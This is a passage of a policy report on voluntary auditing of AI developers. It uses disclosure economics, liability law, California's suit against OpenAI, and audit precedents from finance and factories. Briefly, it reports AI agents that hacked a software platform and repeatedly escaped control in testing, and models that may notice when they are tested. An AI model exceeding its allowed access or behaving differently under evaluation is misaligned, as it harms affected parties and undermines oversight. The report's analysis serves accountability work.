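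| Note of a refusal | What the auditor requested and did not get | Attorneys general and legislators, who may be able to demand it | The missing evidence may be harmless |
| Public resignation | Someone with inside knowledge gave up a job or a client | Journalists, colleagues, people suing the company | Confidentiality duties often keep it vague |

METR puts something like a one-sentence qualified conclusion at the front of its reports. In its four-company pilot, METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues used almost the same sentence about OpenAI in their Hugging Face report. A busy reader can look for this sentence and, if it is missing, ask why. But in the pilot, METR left the sentence unqualified even though companies had removed some interesting supporting details.

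An auditor's note of a refusal is most useful to officials with more power than the auditor. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). An attorney general can subpoena files that an auditor can only request, though a company may resist a subpoena too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened a suit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. If an auditor's note names the missing files, the state's lawyers can request those specific files.

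A public resignation creates a record that others can use years later. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawyers quoted this warning in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) to argue that OpenAI had known its product was dangerous. Auditors can also resign publicly, as some auditors of cryptocurrency companies have done, but only if their contracts let them disclose that they were auditing the company.

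### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an honest auditor has told each developer its score. Customers know that the audits took place but not the results. Developers can publish their scores at no cost but can't fake them.

If all the developers stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Developers above 25 would now publish too, lowering the assumption to 12.5, and so on until only the very worst had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't require a law that compels disclosure. Sanford Grossman developed the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom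 in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Unravelling stops early if customers are unsure whether an audit took place. Ronald Dye modelled this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Suppose customers see a 50% chance that any given developer had an audit. Picture 200 developers, of which 100 had one. The 100 without an audit have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. Among the audited developers, those scoring below some cutoff *t* stay silent. Because scores run evenly from 0 to 100, there are *t* of these developers, and their average is *t*/2. Customers who see silence will therefore assume a quality of:

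(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (100 + *t*)

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this figure must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives:

5,000 + *t*²/2 = 100*t* + *t*²

*t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0

*t* = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

Audited developers that score below about 41 stay silent about their scores, and customers treat them as if they had scored 41. A developer that scored 10 is therefore rated 31 points too high. As a result, customers also mark developers that had no audit down from 50 to 41.

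More generally, if customers put the chance that there was no audit at *q*, the cutoff is 100 × √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*).

| Customers' belief that an audit took place | Audited developers stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

These figures show what the public loses when a company can leave an audit silently. A company that left METR's pilot early would have looked the same as one that METR had never approached. Rumours that it had taken part would have helped only a little, since nearly a quarter of audited developers can hide even when outsiders are 90% sure that a developer was audited. In the model, announcing the audit at the start brings the cutoff down to zero. Repeating an audit also helps. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and if one of the four original companies is missing from the next report, readers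 will want to know why.

Publishing can harm a developer, because a report may reveal trade secrets or help someone sue. Robert Verrecchia added this kind of harm to the analysis in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, then everyone below 20 stays silent even when customers are certain about the audit. A developer scoring 20 would be left with the equivalent of 10 if it published, which is also the average score of the silent developers below it. An auditor can reduce the harm by writing a short public summary that contains no secrets. This also makes the excuse "we can't publish for security reasons" harder to believe.

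The theory also assumes suspicious readers, but real ones are often too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could reveal or hide it, and the other had to guess it. Players hid low numbers, and many guessers overestimated them unless they repeatedly learned the right answer afterwards. The public rarely gets this feedback about AI developers, so an auditor shouldn't rely on readers to infer that a withheld report is unfavourable. It should negotiate the right to publish a sentence such as "The company received our report on 3 March and has not agreed to its release."

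### Whether naming companies changes them

The best-known evidence comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians and found that all three did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

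| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The average error of the three named companies fell from 30% to under 8%, while the two unnamed companies averaged 27%. This is good evidence that the first audit led companies to act, especially since all three named companies released new versions within months of it.

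The study is weaker evidence that publicity was the reason. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not measure how much either had improved. The auditors had also privately told the named companies their results before publication, and a company might fix a fault just because it has learned about it. With only five companies, other differences between them could also matter.

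This was also an easy case for publicity. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need anyone's consent because they could test products already on sale. The companies could fix the fault by retraining a model, and the fix made the product better for customers. A frontier developer, by contrast, may lose sales to a rival if it delays a release for safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the average developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. The request probably caused most of those disclosures, since developers wrote them in reply to it. The fall is harder to interpret because the researchers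 had revised the indicators and the list of companies had changed. Developers may have become more secretive, but a stricter test would also lower the average.

The index also measures disclosure, which is different from safety. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored one point on the first 29 indicators of the December 2025 edition, which cover training data and computing power. It earned that point for explaining how websites can block its data-collecting software. A developer can also earn a point for admitting that it doesn't know how the people who label its data are treated. OpenAI scored zero on another indicator, for which a developer can earn credit by letting an outsider examine the training data, or possibly by justifying a narrow refusal.

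The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to give developers school-style grades in its AI Safety Index. These are the overall grades of the six companies that appeared in all of the index's first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
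| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | D | F | D |

Five of the six ended with a higher grade than they started with, but the index may not be the cause. In 2025 the European code of practice and California's SB 53 also gave developers reasons to publish safety frameworks. The panel and the indicators changed between editions, which might explain why Zhipu fell to an F and recovered within a year. Because the institute graded these companies from the start, it had no ungraded group to compare them with.

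To get better evidence of whether publicity works, an auditor could measure every company before naming any, then publish the results for a randomly chosen half six months before the rest. If the first half improved faster, publicity would be the likely cause. Delaying publication would be wrong for an urgent danger, but acceptable for something like the quality of record-keeping.

### When a public claim is false

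Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act is the main federal consumer protection law that could apply to a false claim about an audit. It bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The privacy group EPIC (2024) invoked it in a complaint to the FTC about OpenAI. States have similar laws. The claim has to be specific, because courts tend to dismiss a statement like "we take safety seriously" as a boast that no reasonable person relies on. A claim like "An independent auditor found that we followed our framework for all 20 releases" is specific enough that someone can prove it false.

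California's SB 53 is more direct. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to misstate whether they comply with their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An auditor with access to the release file might have settled the dispute in a week.

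The auditor can make false claims about the audit easier to catch by publishing its exact conclusion in one quotable sentence. The contract should require the developer to quote that sentence in full whenever it mentions the audit, and let the auditor publicly correct any misuse.

Companies face stricter rules when they sell shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. In Anthropic's 2026 filing, 93 of 335 pages deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns that it cannot assure investors that its safety efforts will succeed. In an earlier draft, Anthropic warned that models may notice when someone is testing them, according to Wang and Soni's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks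 to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company considers this a significant limit on its ability to assess their safety.

The best-known safety passages in the filing are the company's own warnings, not an auditor's conclusions. The filing mentions outside assessment mainly as a plan. Thezvi's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down on its own. To present an auditor as an expert in such a filing, a developer would need the auditor's written consent. The auditor could then be liable to investors for its part of the filing, so a small non-profit should normally refuse.

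An audit can also make a developer's vague warning to investors misleading. Alphabet, Google's parent company, learned in 2018 of a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users, and an internal memo warned of the consequences of disclosing it. The company then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells investors its safeguards "could fail" may mislead them if an auditor has already reported that they failed.

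Developers also risk having their candid disclosures used against them in court. Anthropic's warning about uninsurable AI disasters appeared in an amended filing on 10 November 2026, and within days four non-profits quoted it in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they use the warning and earlier remarks by the companies' leaders to argue that the developers know how dangerous their products are.

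### When a company has refused a recommendation

Someone who sues a developer for negligence in an American court must generally show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused their loss through that failure. A recommendation that the developer refused helps mainly with the second point, because it shows that the developer knew about a danger and a way to reduce it.

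Judge Learned Hand gave a simple version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Courts rarely have exact figures, but suppose an auditor recommends a $4 million fix for a fault with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so refusing looks careless. But if the company replied at the time that the fix would prevent only half of such accidents, and had test results to prove it, the expected benefit was $2.5 million and the refusal looks sensible.

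Evidence that a company knew of a danger can also increase the damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that had caught fire. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company had known of cheap ways to protect it.

Several rules of evidence affect how an auditor should keep its records.

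- A court may not accept an absent auditor's report as proof that a fault existed, but it can accept the same report as proof that the company received a warning. The auditor should record when it delivered each recommendation and to whom.
- A plaintiff generally cannot prove negligence by pointing to repairs that a company made after the accident. A developer therefore has less to fear from adopting a recommendation late than its lawyers may suggest.
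- A developer may hire the auditor through a law firm and argue that the report is a confidential legal document. This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

None of this helps if the recommendation had nothing to do with the harm. For example, if a developer rejected a recommendation to keep its logs for a year and a model then deleted a customer's files, keeping the logs that long would not have prevented the deletion.

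### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit shows how a state can use outside findings without an AI regulator. Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with the public's rights. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, broke its internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

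Outside findings support the state's argument that Hugging Face was not an isolated case, since both OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than outside researchers had found or OpenAI had disclosed. Even competent outside auditors can therefore miss part of a problem, and in this case it took an official inquiry to get the larger number.

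According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which is close to a refused recommendation. If the researchers put that advice in writing before July, with dates and names, it could become one of the state's strongest pieces of evidence.

OpenAI uses outside work in its defence. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it had taken since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor should expect both sides to quote its report selectively, so it should state each important limit in the same sentence as the finding it limits.

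A developer's lawyer may also challenge how an auditor ran its tests. Texas, which sued OpenAI in October, cites tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media, and OpenAI replied that some of them may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active. An auditor can avoid this dispute by recording the version, settings and time of every test. Texas also wants a court-approved independent evaluator to approve any new OpenAI model before its release in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. If the court agreed, outside evaluation would become compulsory for OpenAI in Texas without any new AI law.

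Penalties in California are hard to predict because they depend on how courts count violations. Vinyas (2026) notes in *Vinyas's Shortform* that the state can ask for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $200,000, less than the price of a basic audit. But courts can count misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

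A court order or the release of documents could matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that a judge could order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Both could take years, and a settlement might keep the documents private. The parties could also demand the auditors' own notes, so an auditor should never promise an employee that no court will see an interview record.

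Suits like this one may lead developers to disclose less. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI adopted a policy in September of reporting incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, the state used OpenAI's disclosures against it. A rival that had published nothing would have given the state less to quote. Auditors who compare developers can reduce the advantage of silence by giving every company an entry on incidents, with "supplied no data" for those that disclose nothing.

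## How audits worked in finance without a regulator

Companies paid for audits to attract investors and lenders long before governments required them to. An investor or lender who doubts a company's accounts can refuse to fund it, a power most critics of AI developers lack. Four parts of finance have relied on voluntary audits or similar checks, with mixed results.

| Setting | Who wanted the check | Criteria | What refusal cost the company | How well it worked |
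|---|---|---|---|---|
| US listed companies before 1934 | Investors and, from 1932, the New York Stock Exchange | The company's own accounting methods, within broad limits | Little if its shares already traded; from July 1933, a new applicant could not normally list | Most companies had auditors, but enforcement was weak |
| Private companies | Mainly banks | Accounting rules | Sometimes dearer loans or no loan | Lenders trusted audited figures more; the effect on interest is disputed |
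| Hedge funds | Large investors | The investigators' list of good practices | In theory the investment, in practice often nothing | Investigators caught many false statements, but money kept coming in |
| Cryptocurrency companies | Customers and, later, investors | Often whatever the company chose to show | Little, until the company needed new investors | Several companies with reassuring reports had serious problems |

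### American companies before the securities laws

Congress passed the first general federal rules on company audits in the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The 1934 Act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which within months required audited accounts from companies on the stock exchanges. Most of them already had an auditor. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the annual reports of 1,528 public companies for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of companies had an auditor in 1900, but about 80% did in 1933. The SEC's requirement raised the share by eight percentage points at most.

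Companies audited without a regulator tended to choose auditors with many clients and experience in their industry, whereas banks before 2008 shopped for lenient credit ratings. An auditor with many clients risks more by approving false accounts than by offending one client. The companies' choices are evidence that a market can reward independence.

The figures probably make the voluntary system look better than it was. Bourveau and colleagues could study only companies whose annual reports survive in two archives, so companies that published nothing are missing. The companies in their sample that never had an audit were also much larger and more profitable than the rest. A highly profitable company has less need to please investors.

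The New York Stock Exchange put pressure on companies that wanted to list their shares to have their accounts audited. From April 1932 it asked each applicant, except certain railways, to promise audited annual accounts, according to the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934). From July 1933 applicants also had to submit an auditor's certificate for their latest year. These rules did not bind companies already listed. Kreuger & Toll, a Swedish-run conglomerate that resisted audits, raised large sums from American investors before it went bankrupt in 1932 and turned out to be a pyramid scheme.

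The exchange and the accountants also had to agree on criteria. The accountants wanted each company to choose its own methods, disclose them, and use them consistently from year to year, rather than follow a single set of detailed rules. A company could spread the cost of a factory over its useful life in several respectable ways, and the charge for a given year could differ by 100% or more depending on which it chose. But the accountants did propose five principles for every company, such as not counting a profit before making the sale.

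In January 1933 the New York Stock Exchange asked listed companies to have their auditors answer six questions, including whether the auditors had received all the information they needed. Most of the companies with regular auditors replied. The exchange reported that the answers revealed very substantial problems in a few cases and minor ones in many more (New York Stock Exchange, 1933). It also warned that audits of the time were not designed to catch theft by employees, and wanted auditors to say so in their reports.

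### Whether the law added anything

The economist George Benston argued in 1969 and 1973 that the 1934 Act had done little for investors. He compared companies that had already published their sales figures with companies that the Act forced to start. The two groups' share returns and risk did not change significantly relative to each other. He also searched earlier writing on finance and found no evidence that fraud had been more common before the Act. Bourveau and colleagues' results support his argument as it applies to audits. When the SEC forced companies to hire auditors, their shares did not become significantly more valuable or easier to trade, relative to the shares of companies that had already hired auditors voluntarily.

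The law professor Joel Seligman replied in 1983 that Benston had searched badly and that fraud had been much more common before the Act. Writers of the time would also have missed some fraud, because practices such as insider trading were not yet illegal. In a later article for ProMarket, Seligman criticised a similar study by George Stigler, who had compared new shares issued in the 1920s with shares issued after the SEC's creation. With Stigler's errors corrected, the later shares did better relative to the market than the earlier ones in four of the five years after issue, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

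A newer test is more persuasive because it covers only the three days around each company's earnings announcement. Investors should react more strongly to figures they trust. Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, found that share prices did react more strongly to earnings after the Act. The change was greater for companies that had previously withheld their sales figures, and for companies in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. In the SEC's first four years, it won 288 permanent injunctions and the Department of Justice secured 403 criminal convictions. Binz and Graham could not separate the audit requirement from the rest of the Act or compare its benefits with its costs.

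The two sets of results are compatible. Investors had already persuaded most companies to hire auditors, so the Act probably did more by imposing common rules and punishing false figures than by requiring audits. If AI follows the same pattern, getting every developer to hire an auditor, as the White House Accord asks, will be easier than imposing common rules and punishing false reports.

Auditors can still fail under a regulator. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so it would not have exceeded the 15% limit in the accountants' ethics code. But the Houston office that ran the audit depended on Enron far more. An AI auditor should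 therefore measure its dependence on a developer for each office or team as well as for the whole organisation.

Andersen's other clients abandoned it, as Scholl notes, but Enron's investors had already lost their money. Auditors of listed companies had largely supervised themselves until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them.

### Private companies that choose an audit

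Most private companies in the United States have no legal duty to hire an auditor, so researchers can compare borrowing costs between companies that hire one and companies that don't. In *The Value of Auditor Assurance*, Blackwell, Noland and Winters (1998) studied 212 revolving credit agreements, which let a company borrow and repay repeatedly up to a limit. After allowing for differences in risk and loan terms, they found that audited companies paid about a quarter of a percentage point less interest, and that the smallest companies benefited most.

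Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, used a much larger database in which about three-quarters of the companies had no audit. He found a difference in interest rates of 0.64 percentage points, which became 0.69 in a later version. Looking for a reason, he found that audited profits better predicted the next year's cash flow, mainly because auditors improved the estimates in the accounts, such as how much customers would eventually pay. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when they set the interest rate.

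Better-run companies might be more likely to choose an audit. Minnis tried to allow for this by modelling the choice of an audit and the interest rate together, using regulatory differences between states that affected the supply of auditors. Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, doubted that this solved the problem. A bank may know a company's owner well, read the company's tax returns and check its credit score, but Minnis's data covered none of these. Some of the audits were also not really voluntary.

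Other studies have found conflicting results on whether audits make borrowing cheaper. Cassar cites a representative survey of 1,481 American private companies in which audits made no difference to the cost of borrowing, and a Korean study that followed companies over time and found that interest rates fell when a company switched to having an audit. Comparing a company with its own past is a better design, although a company might hire an auditor just as its business improves, which could also lower its interest rate.

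A change in British law provided a cleaner test of what outsiders learn when a company chooses to be audited. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied 5,139 small private companies that had to have an audit in 2003 but could drop it in 2004, when 3,440 kept it and 1,699 did not. The study's main comparison concerns the companies that kept the audit. They received the same assurance in both years, so any change in their credit ratings should reflect the news that they wanted an audit.

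Credit ratings rose for companies that kept the audit and fell for those that dropped it, according to Lennox's summary in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*. The fall is harder to interpret because it could reflect the loss of the audit, the bad signal sent by dropping it, or both. A credit rating is also only an opinion about whether a company will repay its debts.

The companies that kept the audit had paid an average of £5,680 for it in 2003, compared with £4,270 for those that later dropped it. If Minnis's 0.69-percentage-point saving applied in Britain, a company would have to borrow about £820,000 for the interest saved to cover the £5,680 fee. Many small companies borrow less than that, so they would need another reason to pay for an audit.

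Voluntary audits can also attract riskier companies. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,420 small private companies between 2006 and 2022. Companies that chose an audit paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher than those that did not, whether or not they used one of the four largest accounting firms. The researchers attribute this to risky companies hiring auditors because banks would not otherwise lend to them.

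A frontier developer that volunteers for an audit could likewise be the most careful company in the industry or the one with the most problems to explain. There are too few developers to tell these possibilities apart statistically, so customers should judge a developer by what the auditor found and give it little credit just for hiring one.

### What investigators found at hedge funds

Hedge funds manage money for institutions and wealthy people, and in the 2000s many American funds could choose whether to register with the SEC. Large investors therefore hired specialist firms to check a fund before they invested, which investors call due diligence. The investigators interviewed the manager at the fund's offices, checked the staff's backgrounds, and asked banks and other outside firms to confirm what the manager had told them. They also compared the fund with a list of good practices. For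 example, moving money should require one signature from inside the fund and one from an independent outsider, and someone other than the manager should value investments that rarely trade.

*Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) analysed 444 of these reports, written between 2003 and 2008 by a single firm. In 21% of cases the manager had misrepresented past legal or regulatory problems. In 28% the investigators found other statements that were wrong or that they could not verify. These managers knew a professional would check their answers, so an AI auditor should not assume that the prospect of a check is enough to keep a developer honest.

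The sample does not represent all hedge funds, because investors tended to order reports on funds that had recently done very well or that worried them. Brown and colleagues tried to correct for this. They also built a risk score from the reports, which predicted failures even among funds whose reports they had not used. One of the most consistent warning signs was a fund not using one of the four largest accounting firms.

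Most of the funds' auditors would not discuss their work with the investigators, and some would not even confirm that a fund was their client, although the fund had given permission. In those cases, the investigators could not tell whether an audit report was genuine. An AI auditor can prevent this by having the developer agree in the contract that the auditor may confirm to anyone who asks which reports it has issued.

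Investors as a whole followed high past returns and did not put less money into riskier funds. The typical report came out about three months after a fund's performance had peaked, when money was arriving fastest. Some of the clients who paid about $12,500 for a report may have avoided the fund, but investors who had not seen the report could take their place.

The same thing happened with Bernard Madoff, whose fraud came to light in December 2008. The advisory firm Aksia had warned its clients in 2007 to avoid funds that invested with him, partly because his auditing firm had only one active accountant. The warning protected Aksia's clients, but other people kept investing for another year. A bank that commissions a private audit of an AI developer can protect itself in the same way and leave everyone else uninformed.

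### Cryptocurrency's partial reports

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had its 2020 and 2021 accounts audited. It collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. It had lent much of that money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The SEC later accused Prager Metis, which had audited FTX's international business, of failing to follow auditing standards and of not understanding the risk from FTX's ties to Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the charges, with a penalty of $745,000 for the FTX audits.

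FTX's investors had good reason to look closely, since they put more than $1.8 billion into the company. They could have refused to invest until they had seen better evidence. But investors with money at risk do not always check, especially when they are competing to get into a fashionable company.

After the collapse, other exchanges tried to reassure customers with "proof of reserves". Typically, an exchange shows that it controls certain digital wallets, whose contents anyone can see. It then publishes a single code computed from all its customers' balances, and each customer can check that the code includes their own balance. An accountant may compare the total held in the wallets with the total of customers' balances.

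Some exchanges published only the first part, which shows assets without liabilities. Even the fuller version usually leaves out money the exchange owes to anyone other than customers. Suppose an exchange holds $10 billion in coins and owes its customers $9 billion. Its reserves of 111% look safe, but if it also owes lenders $3 billion, it is $2 billion short. An exchange could also borrow coins for the day of the check and return them the next morning.

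The accounting firm Mazars produced a report of this kind for Binance, the largest exchange, in December 2022. It covered only bitcoin at a single moment, and Mazars gave no opinion on whether Binance was solvent. Nine days later, Mazars suspended such work for all its cryptocurrency clients, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports. Binance lost its accountant but remained the largest exchange the following year. Mazars could have avoided some of the trouble by stating at the top of the report that it had not examined Binance's other debts. AI auditors face the same danger of being misunderstood if a developer advertises a narrow test as proof that its models are safe.

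Tether issues a digital token that is supposed to be worth exactly one dollar, and backs it with reserves. For years it published attestations, which in this industry are accountants' reports on whether the reserves were sufficient on a given date. New York's attorney general found that in September 2017 a sister company had moved $382 million into Tether's account on the day an accountant was to check it. In 2021 a federal regulator fined Tether $41 million for false claims about its reserves. The regulator found that Tether had held enough ordinary currency to back its tokens on only 27.6% of the days it examined between 2016 and 2018. Officials with legal powers found these problems after a voluntary check on a single day had missed them.

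Okoth (2026) reported that Tether still had not completed a full audit by March 2026, twelve years after its founding, but its tokens in circulation were worth more than $184 billion. Its customers were much less suspicious of a missing audit than the theory of disclosure assumes. An audit then became more valuable to Tether because investors and bankers reportedly wanted audited accounts before they would take part in a share sale of up to $20 billion, according to BingX's *Tether Taps KPMG for First Full Audit of USDT Reserves*. Tether's expansion in the United States, where the GENIUS Act of 2025 had set rules for such tokens, also made an audit more valuable, so market pressure was not the only reason for it.

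That month Tether announced that it had hired one of the four largest accounting firms, Garcia (2026) reported. Staff from the firm, KPMG, spent weeks handling gold bars in a Swiss vault to check about 150 tons of bullion, according to Roberts (2026). In August Tether announced that KPMG had given Tether's 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning that it found them fairly stated.

This is far better evidence than the attestations, but Tether released neither the accounts nor KPMG's opinion letter (The Defiant, *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*). KPMG also used the standards for private companies instead of the PCAOB standards that the GENIUS Act sets for licensed American issuers. The opinion was already becoming outdated, too, because the reserves Tether held beyond what it owed had shrunk since the end of 2025 (Pratt, 2026, *Tether Completes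 First Big Four Audit as KPMG Signs Off*). An AI developer that announces a clean audit but withholds the report leaves its customers in a similar position, and its models may change faster than Tether's reserves.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Voluntary audits worked best in finance when the people who stood to lose money could withhold it, when companies followed common rules, and when someone could later check the figures. Each condition holds only partly for AI developers.

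A developer's investors can lose everything they put in, so they have some reason to ask for an audit. But the outsiders a dangerous model could harm have no money in the company to withhold. Investors may even gain if a developer skips a precaution and releases its model sooner. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits, which puts them in a similar position to the large, profitable companies that did without auditors before 1934.

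A stock exchange could try to repeat what New York did in July 1933 and refuse to list an AI developer that has not had a safety audit. If the rule applied only to new listings, it would not cover Google or Meta, which are already listed. American exchanges also now need the SEC's approval for their rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out a Nasdaq rule on board diversity because it considered the subject too remote from the purposes of the 1934 Act. A safety audit is more closely connected to investors' losses, but a developer could still challenge the rule in court.

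AI has nothing like common accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are only just emerging. In the meantime, auditors could borrow the accountants' compromise of 1932 and let each developer choose how to measure a danger, provided it publishes the method and announces any change. Readers could then tell whether a model's score improved because the model became safer or because the developer switched to an easier test. The compromise suits accounts better than safety, however. An investor can adjust for a cautious or generous way of counting profit, but a danger threshold that is set too high remains dangerous even if the developer applies it consistently.

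Auditors can check some of a developer's past claims about as reliably as an accountant can count gold bars, for example by rerunning a stored test or looking up the date of a release approval. They cannot check a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that reliably. Even if the chance were 1% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the claim is true.

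Minnis's test of whether profits predicted the next year's cash suggests a partial solution. Before a release, the developer could predict the number of some common event, such as successful attacks on its safeguards that it will record in the next six months. The auditor could then compare the prediction with the logs. If the developer's predictions were repeatedly too optimistic, readers would have reason to doubt its estimates of rarer dangers, although accurate predictions would not prove those estimates right.

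## How audits worked in supply chains, technology companies and industrial safety

Investors and lenders pay for audits to protect their own money. Audits of factories, internet companies and power stations should also protect people who have no say in hiring the auditor, such as garment workers, internet users and the neighbours of a reactor.

| Scheme | Who wanted it | What the auditors can see | What the public learns | What a bad result costs |
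|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory audits | Clothing brands under pressure from campaigners | The factory on the day of the visit, its records, some workers | Usually only that a certificate exists | Possibly some orders |
| Global Network Initiative | Technology companies, campaigners, investors and academics | Internal documents and staff, within legal and commercial limits | A summary and a verdict | A plan to fix the problem, then a special review |
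| German boiler associations | Boiler owners | The boiler, inside and out | Little | Repairs, or the loss of insurance |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers | Sample products and the factory that makes them | Whether a product carries the label | No label, and so fewer buyers |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Owners of American reactors | The plant in operation, its staff and records | Almost nothing | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance |

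### The Karachi certificate

On 20 August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that two inspectors had visited the factory and passed it in nine areas, including health and safety. Many workers could not escape because fire exits were inadequate, staircases were blocked and windows were barred, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*.

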